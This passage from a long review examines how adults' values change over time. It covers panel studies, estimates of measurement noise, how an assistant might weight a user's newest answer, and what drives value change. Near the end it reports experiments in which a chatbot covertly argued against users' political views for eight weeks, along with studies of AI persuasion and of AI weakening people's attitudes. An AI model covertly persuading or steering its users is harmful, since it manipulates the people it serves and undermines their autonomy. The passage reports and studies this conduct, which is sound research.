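Lersch tested the models on 428 measures from six long-running panels in Australia, Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. The series covered between three and 36 years and included up to 18 surveys. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, summarises the results: 297 measures favoured life course adaptation, 112 settled dispositions and none active updating. The equation for active updating does not allow for fluctuation, which may be why it did so badly.

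Lersch concludes that people change persistently during adult life, but the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. An increase of that size would move someone from the median to only the 53rd percentile. Lersch also found that answers fluctuated substantially from year to year.

Lersch and the team of Kiley and Vaisey differ mostly in emphasis. Kiley and Vaisey also found some lasting change on 108 of their 183 items, and the changes Lersch found were small. The number of items that favour each model can't show how important change is, because a bigger sample or a longer panel will detect smaller changes.

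How much people's values change doesn't show why they change. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, points out that the settled dispositions and life course adaptation theories both predict little change in most adults. In the first, people stay stable because early experiences fixed their outlook, and in the second, because their social position usually stays the same. A better test is whether events such as marriage or unemployment change people's outlook. Keskintürk found that these events had no substantive effect on political orientations, though this leaves open whether they affect broader values.

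### How much of the variation is lasting change

Edelmann and colleagues, who include Kiley and Vaisey, measured how much people change instead of asking whether they do. They combined the data from the earlier studies, which gave them 609 items from seven surveys, and fitted the life course adaptation model to each item. They then divided the variance in answers into three parts:

- *Stable differences between people* are what the model explains if it gives each person a single fixed level, taken from the middle of the years in which she took part.
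- *Lasting change* is the additional variance that the model explains when each person's level can follow her own slope.
- *Fluctuation* is everything left over, including measurement error.

For a typical item, stable differences made up 55% to 70% of the variance, lasting change 3% to 8% and fluctuation 22% to 37%. The researchers' main measure is lasting change as a share of systematic variance, which combines lasting change and stable differences but excludes fluctuation. On this measure, the median across the 609 items was 9.4%, and half of the items were between 5.3% and 13.9%.

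Some of the items asked how important something was in the respondent's life, so they are closer to values than most survey questions:

| How important is ... | Stable differences | Lasting change | Fluctuation | Change as a share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others (Germany) | 54% | 4% | 42% | 7% |
| Travelling and seeing the world (Germany) | 64% | 7% | 29% | 9% |
| Success at work (Germany) | 62% | 9% | 29% | 13% |
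| Being independent (Britain) | 63% | 12% | 25% | 16% |
| Good friends (Britain) | 66% | 16% | 17% | 20% |
| Religion (Australia) | 87% | 5% | 8% | 5% |

Answers about helping others fluctuated about ten times as much as they lastingly changed. If an assistant treated every new answer to that question as a lasting change, it would mostly be reacting to temporary fluctuations. Answers about religion hardly fluctuated at all, so a new answer about religion is much better evidence of lasting change.

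Lasting change also made up a smaller share among college graduates than among other Americans on more than 80% of the General Social Survey items, though most of the differences were under two percentage points. The researchers warn that college may not be the cause, since graduates also differ from other people in age, class and many other ways.

The median of 9.4% compares change with disagreement between people. It is not the percentage of people who changed or the amount they changed by. The same amount of change would produce a larger share in a population whose members had started out closer together. The share also depends on how long the survey lasts. When Edelmann and colleagues repeated the analysis without each person's last answer, the share of lasting change was lower for most items, so a forty-year panel would probably find more of it. A later version of *Quantifying the Importance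 of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 610 items, discusses change that doesn't follow a straight line and reaches the same general conclusion.

### Changes that the models miss

Kiley and Vaisey's φ can't detect a shift that everyone shares. If a pandemic permanently raised every American's concern for security by one point between two surveys, the extra point would go into the intercept, α, and φ would stay the same. Yet an assistant that kept using its users' old answers would be wrong about all of them. Similarly, if everyone moved towards the extremes but kept their order, the change would go into β. A few people making large lasting changes can raise φ as much as many people making small ones.

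Researchers using the settled dispositions model can mistake a repeated error for a baseline. They can also miss very frequent change, because if people made large lasting changes between every pair of surveys, their answers would look like random scatter around a fixed point.

Life course adaptation can pick up a steady trend that everyone shares, but it misses changes that reverse. Suppose Nora loves novelty at 28, avoids it while her children are small and loves it again at 45, much as openness fell and recovered among the German peace activists. A straight line through her answers would be nearly flat, so the model would count most of a ten-year change as fluctuation. The model also turns sudden changes into gradual ones. If security became more important to her in the year her first child was born and stayed that important, the fitted line would rise slowly before and after the birth.

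### How much weight a new answer deserves

An assistant that asks Nora every year how important security is to her has to decide how far to trust the newest answer. Suppose her true position can drift a little each year, as in active updating, and each answer scatters around it, as in settled dispositions. The assistant keeps a running estimate and moves it part of the way towards each new answer:

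**new estimate = old estimate + w × (new answer − old estimate)**

The best weight, w, depends on two variances. Let f be the variance of the fluctuation in each answer and c the variance that lasting change adds each year. If the old estimate has error variance P just before the new answer arrives, the most accurate weighted average uses

**w = P / (P + f)**

After the update, the remaining error variance is w × f. During the following year Nora may change again, so before the next answer P = wf + c. Over the years w settles at a constant value, and putting this expression for P into the formula for w gives

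**w² = (c / f) × (1 − w)**

This is the steady state of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy readings. The weight w depends only on c/f, the ratio of lasting change to fluctuation. If the variance of answers across people is 1, Edelmann and colleagues' results support a value of about 0.30 for f. Assuming c is 0.005, the ratio is 1/60 and w is about 0.12. If the estimate for Nora is 4 and she now answers 5, the new estimate should be 4.12.

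Faster change makes the newest answer more informative:

| Yearly variance from lasting change | Typical change in ten years (standard deviations) | Weight of the newest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

A low weight protects the estimate against bad months but makes the assistant slow to detect a real change. If Nora's true position jumped from 4 to 5 and stayed there, an assistant using a weight of 0.12 would take between five and six years to move its estimate from 4 to 4.5. With a weight of 0.33, it would take less than two years.

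The studies disagree too much about the rate of change to settle how much weight an assistant should give a user's newest answer. If people typically move by Lersch's 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, the weight should be only about 0.04. The Dutch value panel suggests faster change. With the reliability of .53 and the true twelve-year correlation of .83 estimated earlier, lasting change adds a variance of about 0.015 a year and fluctuation has a variance of 0.47, which gives a weight of 0.16. For the Dutch Millennials, whose true correlation was about .64, the weight would be 0.23, so an assistant should probably update faster for a user in her twenties than for one in her fifties.

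These weights also assume that the fluctuations in successive answers are unrelated. This assumption is reasonable for answers a year apart, but not for ten purchases in one exhausting week. An assistant that treated those purchases as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident that Nora had changed.

### Repeated moral judgements collected for an AI

Researchers who train AI systems on people's choices face the same problem over much shorter periods. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patient descriptions covered eight features, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and expected years of life gained. Participants could do up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over about two weeks.

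Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make people less likely to recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 of them who completed at least three sessions.

On average, between 6% and 20% of a person's answers to a repeated comparison differed from her most common answer, depending on the comparison. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and higher when the features were more evenly split. These are percentages of answers, so they don't show what share of people changed their moral views. Someone who tossed a coin every time would differ from her most common answer in only 34% to 38% of cases, depending on whether she saw the comparison six or ten times.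 The highest observed rate, 20%, is more than half of that.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and tested how often the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (the correlation was −.12). Some of the disagreement must come from the fitting, because 60 choices are few for estimating the weights of eight features, and inconsistent answers make the estimates worse.

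The researchers then split participants at the median on both the consistency of their answers and the agreement between their fitted models. This left 147 people who were stable on both measures and 153 who were unstable on both. Because the cut-offs were medians, the sizes of these groups don't show how common instability is. The unstable group was harder to predict. Neural networks that were each trained on one person's choices to score patients had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on choices pooled from all participants, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models in every group.

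Higher error rates could reflect randomness in people's choices rather than networks that had learnt the wrong preferences. But in the unstable group, networks trained on the first, third or fourth session made more mistakes the further ahead they had to predict, and constant random noise would not produce this pattern. A real change in people's priorities would, but so would growing carelessness as the sessions went on.

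The same ambiguity arises with the people who looked most stable. Over the sessions, they based their choices on fewer features and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case an AI should learn from their later choices. Or they may have grown tired and stopped reading the whole description, which would make their earlier choices the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons.

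## What makes adult values change, including the use of AI

Nora may rate security higher at 40 than she did at 28 because she had a child, lost a job, moved abroad, spent years among cautious colleagues, or talked every evening to a chatbot that favoured caution. Her scores could be the same in each case, but she might judge the change differently depending on its cause. Psychologists know less about these causes than about how much values change.

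### Two routes to a new value

Bardi and Goodwin (2011) explain in *The Dual Route to Value Change* that values resist change because people remember events that fit their values, forget or reinterpret those that don't, and seldom examine the values themselves. Change therefore usually has to start with something in their surroundings, and can then take two routes.

On the *automatic* route, a cue activates a value without the person noticing. Bardi and Goodwin imagine a woman who has just moved to a more individualistic country. Her flatmate invites her to a spa, speaking the local language. She associates that language with pleasure and independence, so she goes without thinking much about the cost. On the *effortful* route, something makes a person reconsider a value. In experiments by the psychologist Gregory Maio and others, asking people to write down reasons for their values changed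 how important they rated those values, except for values they already had good arguments for.

Most such changes fade. A change usually lasts only if the same cue or challenge recurs, as when someone hears a new language every day. A single event can be enough if it makes someone think a value through and connect it with other parts of their life. On this theory, one-off events should mostly cause fluctuations, while living in a new setting for years can shift a person's baseline.

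Bardi and Goodwin name five processes that can start a change:

- *Priming* is the activation of a value by a cue. Chinese people who were fluent in English gave individualistic values higher priority when they answered a values survey in English than when they answered in Chinese.
- *Adaptation* is adjustment to what a situation rewards. People come to care less about goals they can't pursue, but security is an exception, because people who lack it want it more.
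- *Identification* with a group can lead people to adopt its values. New employees' values changed more when they spent time with mentors at work.
- *Consistency maintenance* is the effort to make values fit one's behaviour and self-image. Rokeach asked people to rank their values, then told them that their ranking made them look selfish, for example, and many changed it.
- *Direct persuasion* is the most obvious process, but Bardi and Goodwin expect it to account for little change, because people resist attacks on values that are central to how they see themselves.

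The priming experiments mostly compared different people after a single cue, so they can't show how much any one person changed or whether the effect lasted.

### Gains in one value and losses in its opposite

*The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) tested whether opposed values change in opposite directions, as Schwartz's circle implies. Four groups each answered a values questionnaire twice.

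| People | Interval | Significant changes in the average | Variation in change captured by two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 811 school students in and around Germany, mean age 15 | 9 months | Power, achievement and self-direction rose; benevolence and universalism fell | 36% |
| 129 British first-year students, mean age 20 | 1 year | Power rose; benevolence fell | 36% |
| 119 British first-year students, mean age 20 | 3 months | Power and universalism rose | 33% |
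| 135 Australian adults, mean age 39 | 2 years | Hedonism rose | 33% |

For each value, the researchers subtracted each person's first score from their second. They then mapped the changes, placing values that tended to rise and fall together close to each other. In all four groups, the map roughly matched Schwartz's circle. The match was weakest after three months, when people who came to value stimulation more tended to value hedonism less (r = −.26), although the two are neighbours on the circle.

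The scoring guarantees some trade-off. The three student groups' scores were centred on each person's own average, so a gain in one value had to be offset by losses in others. If k changes always add up to zero, and all have the same variance and the same correlation ρ with one another, then

**ρ = −1 / (k − 1)**

which is −.11 for ten values. The Australians had to choose their most and least important values from lists, which also forces a trade-off. But this arithmetic would spread the losses evenly, whereas in the data they fell mainly on the opposite side of the circle.

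The last column of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten centred scores changed independently, two dimensions would capture about 22% of the variation in a very large sample. In a sample of 120 they would capture close to 30%, because the method also picks up chance patterns. The best evidence therefore comes from the school students, who were not adults. The researchers also acknowledge that, with only two surveys, they couldn't tell lasting change from fluctuation. An assistant that learns Nora now cares more about security has some reason to check whether she still wants adventure, but not enough to assume she doesn't.

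### Life events

The Australians also reported which of 33 life events they had experienced between the two surveys. Each event carried a fixed number of points, from 20 for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher totals had changed their values more (r = .25), so life events accounted for about 6% of the differences in how much people changed. Younger people changed slightly more than older ones (r = −.15).

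Bardi, Lee and colleagues studied 124 people, too few to support their conclusion that life events matter more than age. In a regression that included both, the coefficients were .24 for events and −.16 for age, each with a standard error of about .09, so the difference in size could easily be chance. Among the specific values, events predicted the amount of change only for tradition, and they didn't predict its direction. The researchers suggest that a shock may make some people more devout and others less.

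*Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014), a smaller study, analysed nine yearly surveys of 79 Americans who were about 45 at the start. Participants reported many good and bad events, but these were unrelated to changes in their values. More than half had a graduate degree, so they may have been unusually settled. With so few participants, the study may also have missed a real effect. A study of 79 people that compared only two dates would miss a correlation of .25 about 40% of the time, though nine surveys make a miss less likely. Keskintürk's finding that marriage and unemployment barely affect political orientations also suggests that the effects of life events are small.

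Combining different life events into one score may hide their effects, because a divorce and a promotion could change the same value in opposite directions. Studies of a single event avoid this problem.

**Parenthood.** In an experiment that Bardi and Goodwin describe, British students who imagined having a child rated self-transcendence higher than other students did. Actual parenthood may have a different effect. Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime* summarises a study by Lönnqvist and colleagues (2018), who followed Finnish couples from pregnancy until three months after the birth. Mothers who had valued self-direction and stimulation relatively highly moved towards security and conformity, though three months is too short to tell whether such a change will last. Bardi and Goodwin also cite a study in which differences between men's and women's values grew after they became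 parents.

**Attacks and war.** After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Finnish school and university students rated security higher and stimulation lower than similar students had before. The importance of security later returned to its earlier level, as the theory predicts when a danger passes. The study compared matched groups rather than following the same people, so it can't show how any individual changed. Security also became more important to people after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995 and the London bombings in 2005. The evidence on war is less direct. American newspapers used more words related to security at the start of the Second World War and during the Cold War, but what newspapers printed may differ from what their readers valued.

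A pandemic should also make people value security more for as long as they feel threatened. The Dutch analysis by Smallenbroek and Stanciu can't test this because its data end in 2019.

### Selection and socialisation

Police officers might value conformity more than other people do because police work changes them (*socialisation*) or because people who already value conformity join the police (*selection*). A survey of serving officers can't distinguish between these explanations. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, instead measured people's values near the start of a new stage of life and again later.

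They first surveyed 81 English police trainees in their second week, before they had worked with experienced officers. Compared with 912 Britons of similar age, the trainees already valued conformity and power more and self-direction less. Whether someone was a trainee explained about 7% of the variation in these three values. (The paper labels this figure *d*, which measures the gap between averages, but its test statistics show it is a share of variance.) The two groups answered different questionnaires, which may have affected the size of the gap.

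Thirty-nine trainees answered again nine months later, after having the chance to make arrests and deal with confrontations. Their averages on the three values had not changed significantly, and the share of variation explained by being a trainee was slightly lower, at 5%. The study is good evidence of selection but weak evidence against socialisation, because it was designed to detect changes of about half a standard deviation. A gradual change over a career would amount to much less than that in nine months.

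The researchers found a similar pattern when they surveyed 131 psychology students and 65 business students at the start of each of their three years at an English university. In the first survey, the psychology students already valued benevolence and universalism more than the business students did, and power less. The students' subject explained about 20% of the variation in these values, and the gap between the two groups didn't grow significantly over the next two years.

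The students might have changed in their first few weeks, before the first survey, so the researchers also surveyed 107 people 8 to 11 months before they were due to start. All were fairly or completely sure of their choice of subject. The differences were already present, with prospective business students rating power 1.29 points higher on a nine-point scale than prospective psychology students did, and universalism 0.52 points lower.

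Some individual students' values did change in ways that matched their career plans. For example, psychology students who were considering management in their third year valued power more than they had in their first. But the researchers asked about careers only in the third year, so they can't tell whether the plans changed the values or the reverse.

Socialisation was more evident among Polish migrants to Britain than among the trainees or students. The researchers followed the migrants for about a year and a half from shortly after they arrived, when their values already partly fitted British ones. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that migration changes almost every part of life, whereas a police officer who values independence can still pursue it at weekends. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only three transitions, which also differed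 in length and in the kinds of people involved.

Migrants' values can also change without moving towards those of their new country. In a separate study, people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland came to value security more, although security is not especially important to people in Finland. The migrants probably valued it more because they had become less secure.

Work may also change people slowly. Bardi and Goodwin cite a ten-year study by Kohn and Schooler in which people whose jobs required independent judgement came to value self-direction more. An assistant that chooses job offers for Nora could therefore influence her values without discussing them. If it keeps sending her contracts for work abroad, it also chooses the colleagues and rewards she will adapt to.

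### Conversations with AI about personal matters

People who confide in chatbots may already differ from other people, so researchers need random assignment to separate the effects of AI from those differences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) reports two experiments that used it. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second.

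Afterwards, participants chose a partner for a future conversation of this kind. Of the 529 people who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that experience with either kind of partner makes people more likely to choose that kind again.

Most of that gap seems to come from the conversations with people. Before the conversation, 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen an AI. Afterwards, the share was about two percentage points higher in the AI group and about 17 points lower in the human group. The comparison is rough, because the two questions were worded differently and there was no group without a conversation. But talking to the AI probably persuaded few people who hadn't already wanted one, while talking to a stranger changed many people's minds about strangers. Participants found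 the human listeners much less judgemental than they had expected.

Those are changes in beliefs, which can alter whom someone prefers to confide in without changing how much she values sympathy.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. They also varied whether people typed or spoke, and how expressive ChatGPT's voice was. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

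| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Preference for AI rose by 12.8 percentage points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group, and preference for humans fell by 8.8 points more. Preference for AI also rose more among people who could discuss anything than in the non-personal group, but their preference for humans did not fall significantly more. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the study can show the effect of what people discussed with it, but not how they would have changed without it. The results for the non-personal group suggest that daily use alone has little effect on whom people want to confide in.

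However, the comparison is less reliable because the groups already differed before the study, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were of similar size, random assignment would rarely produce so large a gap. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, mostly because the others dropped out, missed tasks or used the chatbot too little, and these losses may have made the groups different. The researchers adjusted for people's initial preferences, but the groups may also have differed in ways they did not measure.

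People whose conversations included more validation of their feelings were also more likely to prefer an AI afterwards. The researchers didn't randomise the amount of validation, so people who were already warming to ChatGPT may have received more validation because they confided more. The study also measured whom people said they would turn to, not whom they actually turned to.

### Arguments from AI

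Late in November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reported an experiment with 3,160 people. They randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against her existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, for eight weeks
- an unmodified chatbot
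- an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved attitudes toward an economic policy by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. One likely reason is that few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot unprompted, so the covert chatbot had few chances to argue. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments in which people have to listen to an argument probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into such conversations.

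The covert effect is small for a campaign but not small compared with how much people normally change. Lersch found that people changed by 0.07 standard deviations over ten years, on average across many attitudes and values, and the covert effect is about half of that. If the same shift recurred every eight weeks for ten years, it would total about 2.2 standard deviations. The experiment doesn't show that it would recur, and other evidence suggests that much of it would fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

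Open persuasion by AI is effective. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers and world championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Their advantage came largely from supplying more information faster. After coaching, experts could match an AI restricted to human speed and length.

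This helps to explain how AI could change people's opinions quickly without changing their values. Someone who learns new facts about a housing policy may change her mind about it because she still cares about poor tenants. The two-route theory also predicts that people will resist attacks on their values more than they resist arguments about policies, but these experiments did not test that.

AI may also make people less sure of what they think. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, participants discussed issues such as housing and immigration with an AI that tried to strengthen or weaken their views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but showed no sign of increasing it. Bardi and Goodwin expected persuasion to work well when it reinforces values people already hold strongly, but if values behave like these political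 attitudes, AI will weaken them more easily than it strengthens them.

It is less clear how much of this happens outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no real-world evidence of it, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology.

All these AI experiments measured preferences or opinions, and the longest lasted eight weeks. They don't show whether years of using AI change how much people care about security, pleasure or helping others. To find out, researchers would have to give users a values questionnaire at least three times over several years and compare them with similar people who used AI less or differently. Such a study would have to be large. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations is

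**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²**

where r is the correlation between a person's scores at the start and the end. With Lersch's 0.07 for d and the .53 from neighbouring rounds of the Dutch panel for r, each group would need about 2,300 people. Even more would have to enrol, because some would drop out or stop using AI in the way the researchers had assigned.

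## How well people predict their own future values

At 28, Nora could tell her assistant what she expects to care about at 40, and it could plan her savings and career around her answer. That would help only if she can predict how her values will change. The best-known research concludes that people expect too little change. But it compares some people's predictions with other people's memories, and much of the apparent error may come from how the researchers measured change.

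### Predictions compared with memories

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reported that people of all ages think they changed a lot over the past ten years but expect to change little over the next ten. Nearly all of the 19,000 participants came from the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80% were women.

In the first study, 7,519 people aged 18 to 68 rated their current personality on a ten-item questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned them to fill it in again either as they would have done ten years earlier ("reporters") or as they expected to in ten years' time ("predictors"). For each trait, the researchers calculated the size of the difference between a person's two ratings, regardless of direction, and averaged the results. They compared predictors with reporters ten years older, so that 28-year-olds' expectations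 and 38-year-olds' memories covered the same decade of life.

The second study used the same design for ten of Schwartz's values. In the third, people named their favourite type of music, holiday, food and hobby, and their best friend. They then said whether each had been the same ten years earlier or would be the same ten years later.

| | People | Gap between predictors and reporters | Gap in the oldest group |
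|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | −0.14 | no significant difference from other ages |
| Values | 2,717 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| Preferences | 7,130 | −0.19 | −0.08 |

The gaps are standardised regression coefficients, and a negative coefficient means predictors expected less change than reporters remembered. If we treat the coefficients as correlations between groups of equal size, predictors and reporters differed by about 1.0 standard deviation on values, 0.4 on preferences and 0.3 on personality.

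A fourth study, of 170 American online workers, tested whether the illusion costs people money. Some said what they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years, and their average was $129. The others said what they would pay to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play in the coming week, and they averaged $80. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present tastes.

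Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, doubts that this comparison is fair. People may have disliked their old favourite band's later albums or already seen it several times, whereas they can hope that their current favourite's best work is still to come. The payments were also hypothetical, and nobody said what they would pay to see their current favourite next week, so the study doesn't show how far the price would fall as tastes change.

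### Expecting change without knowing its direction

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more basic objection to the first three studies. Suppose Nora rates security at 4 and thinks that in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 3 or 5. Her best single prediction is 4, so the researchers would record a predicted change of zero, although she is certain that she will change by one point. Ten years later, if she remembers her old rating correctly, she will report a change of one point. The gap between the predicted and reported change would look like an illusion, even though her prediction and her memory are both right.

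In general, the change implied by someone's average expectation can't be larger than the average size of the change she expects:

**|E(future rating) − present rating| ≤ E(|future rating − present rating|)**

Here E stands for the average over all possible outcomes, and the vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored. Predictors gave the left-hand side, and reporters gave something close to the right-hand side. The difference can be large. If changes in a value follow a bell curve with an average of +0.2 points and a standard deviation of 1, a perfect forecaster will predict a change of 0.2, but the actual changes will average about 0.8 in size.

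Ellenberg called this "a somewhat subtle mistake, but a bad mistake". *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a post on a psychological statistics blog, supports this criticism. It reports that the effect largely disappeared when readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the raw data, though only some of the data sets could be checked this way.

The study of preferences has a similar flaw. If everyone has a 40% chance of changing best friends within ten years, each predictor should answer "the same", because that is more likely. None will predict a change, but 40% of reporters will remember one. The original questionnaire offered four answers, from 1 (certainly the same) to 4 (certainly different). Predictors could have expressed doubt by choosing 2, and reporters with perfect memories would have averaged 2.2, so the gap would have been small. Quoidbach and colleagues merged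 the four answers into two "for the sake of clarity". In their supplement, they report a coefficient of −.06 for the original scale, about a third of the published −.19 but still statistically significant.

The researchers had partly anticipated the problem that people may not know which way they will change. In a follow-up, they asked 1,163 people either how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years or how much they would change over the next ten. People can answer this without knowing the direction, and those predicting still expected less change than people ten years older remembered. This is the best evidence in the paper against Ellenberg's explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Someone may answer by picturing herself in ten years, and if she doesn't know how she will change, she will picture someone much like herself today. The researchers also didn't repeat this follow-up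 for values, where the gap was largest.

### Two occasions compared with one

Even if predictors and reporters really disagree, the reporters could be the ones who are wrong. To check, Quoidbach and colleagues used MIDUS, a long-running American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about nine years apart. MIDUS used a different questionnaire, so they compared intraclass correlations, which equal 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and fall as the ratings diverge.

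| Ratings compared | Correlation | Occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual ratings about nine years apart (MIDUS) | .52 | two |
| Present and remembered ratings | .51 | one |
| Present and predicted ratings | .65 | one |

The first two figures are almost equal, so the researchers concluded that people remember fairly accurately how much they have changed but underestimate how much they will change.

This conclusion depends on treating .52 as a measure of real change. The MIDUS participants answered on two occasions, with different errors each time, while the French participants gave both ratings in one sitting. If a bad mood lowered someone's rating of her present calmness, she probably started her prediction from that rating, so most of the error cancels out when the two are compared.

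Dividing the MIDUS figure by the reliability of the questionnaire gives an estimate of how stable people's personalities really were. (For an intraclass correlation, this works as long as the group's average hardly moves.)

| Assumed reliability | Corrected MIDUS correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | .52 |
| .90 | .58 |
| .80 | .65 |
| .75 | .69 |
| .70 | .74 |

If the reliability is .75, the true correlation is about .69. The predictions, at .65, would then be roughly right, and the memories, at .51, would exaggerate how much people had changed. The original conclusion holds only if the reliability is well above .80. The correlations for predictions and memories also need correcting, though by less, because people make errors such as ticking the wrong box even within a single sitting. Dividing them by .90, for example, would give .72 for predictions, still close to the truth, and .57 for memories,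 still too low.

Given Ellenberg's point, it seems even less likely that people believed they had finished changing. If they had expected change without knowing its direction, they would have repeated their present ratings, and the correlation would have been close to 1. It was .65, which means that many of them predicted specific changes. The comparison is still rough, because the two samples differed in country, age and questionnaire.

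### Checking predictions against later answers

A better test asks people for a prediction and then measures the same people again. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed two groups of young Americans: 155 college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. At the start, participants rated their personality and ten Schwartz values and predicted their later ratings. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first answers. The graduating students also took a ten-question general knowledge test each time.

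Averaged over all the measures, and ignoring direction, the differences were:

| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Predicted change minus actual change | −0.72 |
| Remembered change minus actual change | −0.51 |
| Predicted change minus remembered change | −0.18 |

People seem to have underestimated change both in advance and afterwards, and to have been only slightly worse in advance. But Molouki and colleagues did not correct for measurement error, and "actual change" is the only one of the three that compares ratings from two occasions. With a reliability of R, someone who has not changed at all will on average appear to change by

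**0.80 × √(2 × (1 − R))**

standard deviations, if the errors follow a bell curve. (The 0.80 is the average distance from zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.) In a footnote, the researchers give two-week retest correlations of .795 for their five-item personality questionnaire and .923 for a ten-item one. Error alone would therefore produce an apparent change of about 0.51 standard deviations on the first and 0.31 on the second. The general pattern appeared on every measure except the ten-item questionnaire, which is what one would expect if error caused much of it. One exception among six measures is weak evidence, however, and the researchers say that the discrepancy between the two questionnaires needs more investigation.

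The knowledge test has the same problem, although its questions have right answers. If someone has a 50% chance of getting each question right, her scores on two ten-question tests will differ by about 1.8 points on average, even if she has learnt and forgotten nothing in between. She could correctly predict no change in her knowledge and still appear to have been wrong.

The smallest difference in the table, −0.18, is the most trustworthy, because predictions and memories each come from a single sitting. It suggests that people expect slightly less change than they later recall. Part of this difference may again arise because people predict a middle value when they don't know which way their values will change.

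### The dispute over life satisfaction

MIDUS also asked people to rate their lives now, ten years earlier and ten years in the future, from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) analysed 2,390 people who had answered in all three waves, about nine years apart. They compared the size of the change people expected at the second wave with the size of the change that followed. They found that 38% were accurate, 26% had expected too much change and 36% too little, and concluded that most people were either accurate or expected too much. However, more people expected too little change than too much.

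Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and found that people had underestimated the size of the changes in their life satisfaction by about 0.15 points on average. They compared life satisfaction to the lifts in a skyscraper, which move constantly while their average height hardly varies. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, got nearly the same result from their own sample, where the average change was 0.97 points and the average prediction was 0.82. They replied that the direction of change also matters, and that people had expected more improvement than they got.

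Both teams agreed that predicted changes were smaller on average, but neither allowed for measurement error. The correlations that Harris and Busseri published make it possible to do so:

| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Present rating, first and second waves | .46 |
| Present rating, second and third waves | .52 |
| Present rating, first and third waves | .45 |
| Present and expected ratings, both at the second wave | .60 |
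| Present and remembered ratings, both at the second wave | .42 |
| Expected rating at the second wave and actual rating at the third | .36 |

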